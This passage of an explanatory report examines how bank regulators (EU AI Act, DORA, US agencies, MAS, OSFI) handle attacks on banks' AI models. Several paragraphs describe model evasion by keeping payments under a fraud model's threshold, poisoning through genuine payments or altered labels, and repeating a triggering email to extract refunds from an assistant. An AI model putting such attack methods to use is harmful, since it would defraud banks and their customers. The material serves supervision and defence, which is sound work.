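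The duties for credit models were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, so a bank cannot breach Article 15 before that date. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial institutions since January 2025. It requires them to manage their IT risks, detect unusual activity, report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of technology suppliers. These duties cover the computers and software that run a fraud model, but DORA does not list attacks on models, as Article 15 of the EU AI Act does.

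DORA's definition of an incident fits some of these attacks better than others. An incident has to compromise the security of network and information systems and harm either data or services. An employee who secretly changes fraud labels has clearly compromised the integrity of data. A thief who keeps a payment just below the model's limit has used the payment system as an honest customer would, so it is hard to say that its security was compromised. The attacker who made 250 genuine payments did not create a false record. A bank that suffered these last two attacks could reasonably conclude that it had no incident to report.

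DORA's strictest tests are more promising. Selected institutions must let testers imitate real attackers on their live systems, normally at least every three years. If the test covers payments, the testers could try to get fraudulent payments past the fraud-detection model as well as break into the server. But a model that the bank retrains every month would change many times between tests.

| Text | Legal force | Fraud model | Credit model for individuals | Letter-reading assistant |
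|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Guidance, not enforceable | Poor performance | Poor performance | Not covered |
| OCC framework | Aid for examiners, no duties for banks | Names attacks, but mainly for other systems | Names attacks, but mainly for other systems | Names attacks |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, from December 2027 | Exempt | Names attacks | Usually not high-risk |
| DORA | Law, since January 2025 | IT security in general | IT security in general | IT security in general |

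In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that also cover generative AI and AI agents. Breaking such guidelines is not an offence, but the authority may consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. Its July 2024 information paper covers deepfakes, phishing, data leaks from generative AI systems, and manipulation of their models.

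### Much of the concern is about AI as a weapon

Supervisors in 2026 have also had to address criminals' use of AI to attack ordinary software. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, discussed Anthropic's Mythos model because it can find software flaws that either defenders or criminals could use. PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares New Playbook to Support Bank AI Adoption* reports that she also questioned whether the current supervisory framework is appropriate. The OCC's spring 2026 risk report warned of persistent threats from state-backed attackers and organised criminals, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The report mentioned data poisoning only in a list of challenges that also included privacy and lack of explainability, as quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

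Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, gives more specific advice in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It suggests detecting unusual behaviour, using AI to respond to attacks faster, testing controls with red teams, and keeping people involved in high-impact decisions. The advice is mainly about AI-enabled attacks, but some of it would also protect models.

Access controls help with both problems. They make it harder for an intruder to steal customer records, change training data or copy a model's parameters, whether or not the intruder uses AI. Calling a customer on a known number can expose a deepfake scam or a payment designed to evade the fraud model. Logs and a tested shutdown procedure also help with both. Red teams help protect the model only if the bank lets them target the model's decisions. A team that tests whether staff click on AI-written emails will not discover that the model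 approves every foreign payment below $651.

Patching software faster does little against evasion or against poisoning through genuine payments, because neither attack needs a software flaw. Checking where fraud labels came from will not stop a criminal from exploiting an unpatched server. Using AI to detect unusual behaviour may give attackers another target, since the detector is often another model they can try to evade or poison.

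### Flexible guidance or binding rules?

Critics of the April guidance object mainly to its lack of rules for generative AI. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework suited language models badly but argues that the agencies should have offered a replacement. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks monitor and test generative AI, but that banks will now have no written guidance on what counts as a good answer. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that criminals target financial institutions heavily and that traditional governance has not kept up.

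The November framework addresses part of this criticism by showing banks what OCC examiners may ask. It does not restore the examiners' power to insist on an answer. They can still use the general rule against unsafe or unsound practices, but they must then show that a weakness endangers the bank, which is difficult when nobody has noticed the attack yet.

The first article also argues that SR 11-7 was more than guidance, because Congress's audit office found it to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding does not prove that banks had a legal duty to follow SR 11-7. The Act determines which documents agencies must send to Congress, and its definition of a rule is broad enough to include a good deal of guidance.

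In October 2025, the American Bankers Association told the White House that current rules already covered nearly all risks from AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). It cited the guidance on model risk management as one example. Six months later, the agencies replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI and that banks may ignore without criticism, so the example no longer supports the claim. However, the association had asked for an update, and the fair lending and cybersecurity requirements it also cited still apply.

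The agencies argue that no single set of practices suits every bank and that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. The OCC tells examiners to consider how AI affects operational, credit and other familiar risks, rather than treat it as a separate category. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* calls this technology-neutral supervision. Its advantage is that a bank cannot avoid scrutiny by using simple software for a dangerous task.

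But a bank can underestimate the harm from a failure if it assumes that errors happen at random. Suppose the letter-reading assistant handles 10,000 emails a month and wrongly pays a $300 refund in response to one in 1,000, for an expected loss of $3,000 a month. A criminal who discovers an email that triggers the error can send it 1,000 times from different accounts and collect up to $300,000. Supervisors could ask banks to calculate how much an attacker could take in this way, without prescribing any technology.

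Supervisors have good reasons not to make particular defences compulsory. Requiring adversarial training would damage some models, as the tests by Simonetto and colleagues showed, and no bank could comply with a rule to detect every backdoor. Banks can, however, run unannounced test attacks, record where their labels came from and limit the loss from any one wrong decision. A supervisor could require these steps and check whether a bank had taken them.

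The AI Act also leaves open how much protection is enough. It requires defences "where appropriate", so the answer will depend largely on technical standards and how strictly the authorities interpret them. In the United States, the agencies announced in April that they would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. They could ask banks whether anyone has tried to manipulate their models, which would give supervisors better evidence of whether attacks are common enough to justify binding rules.
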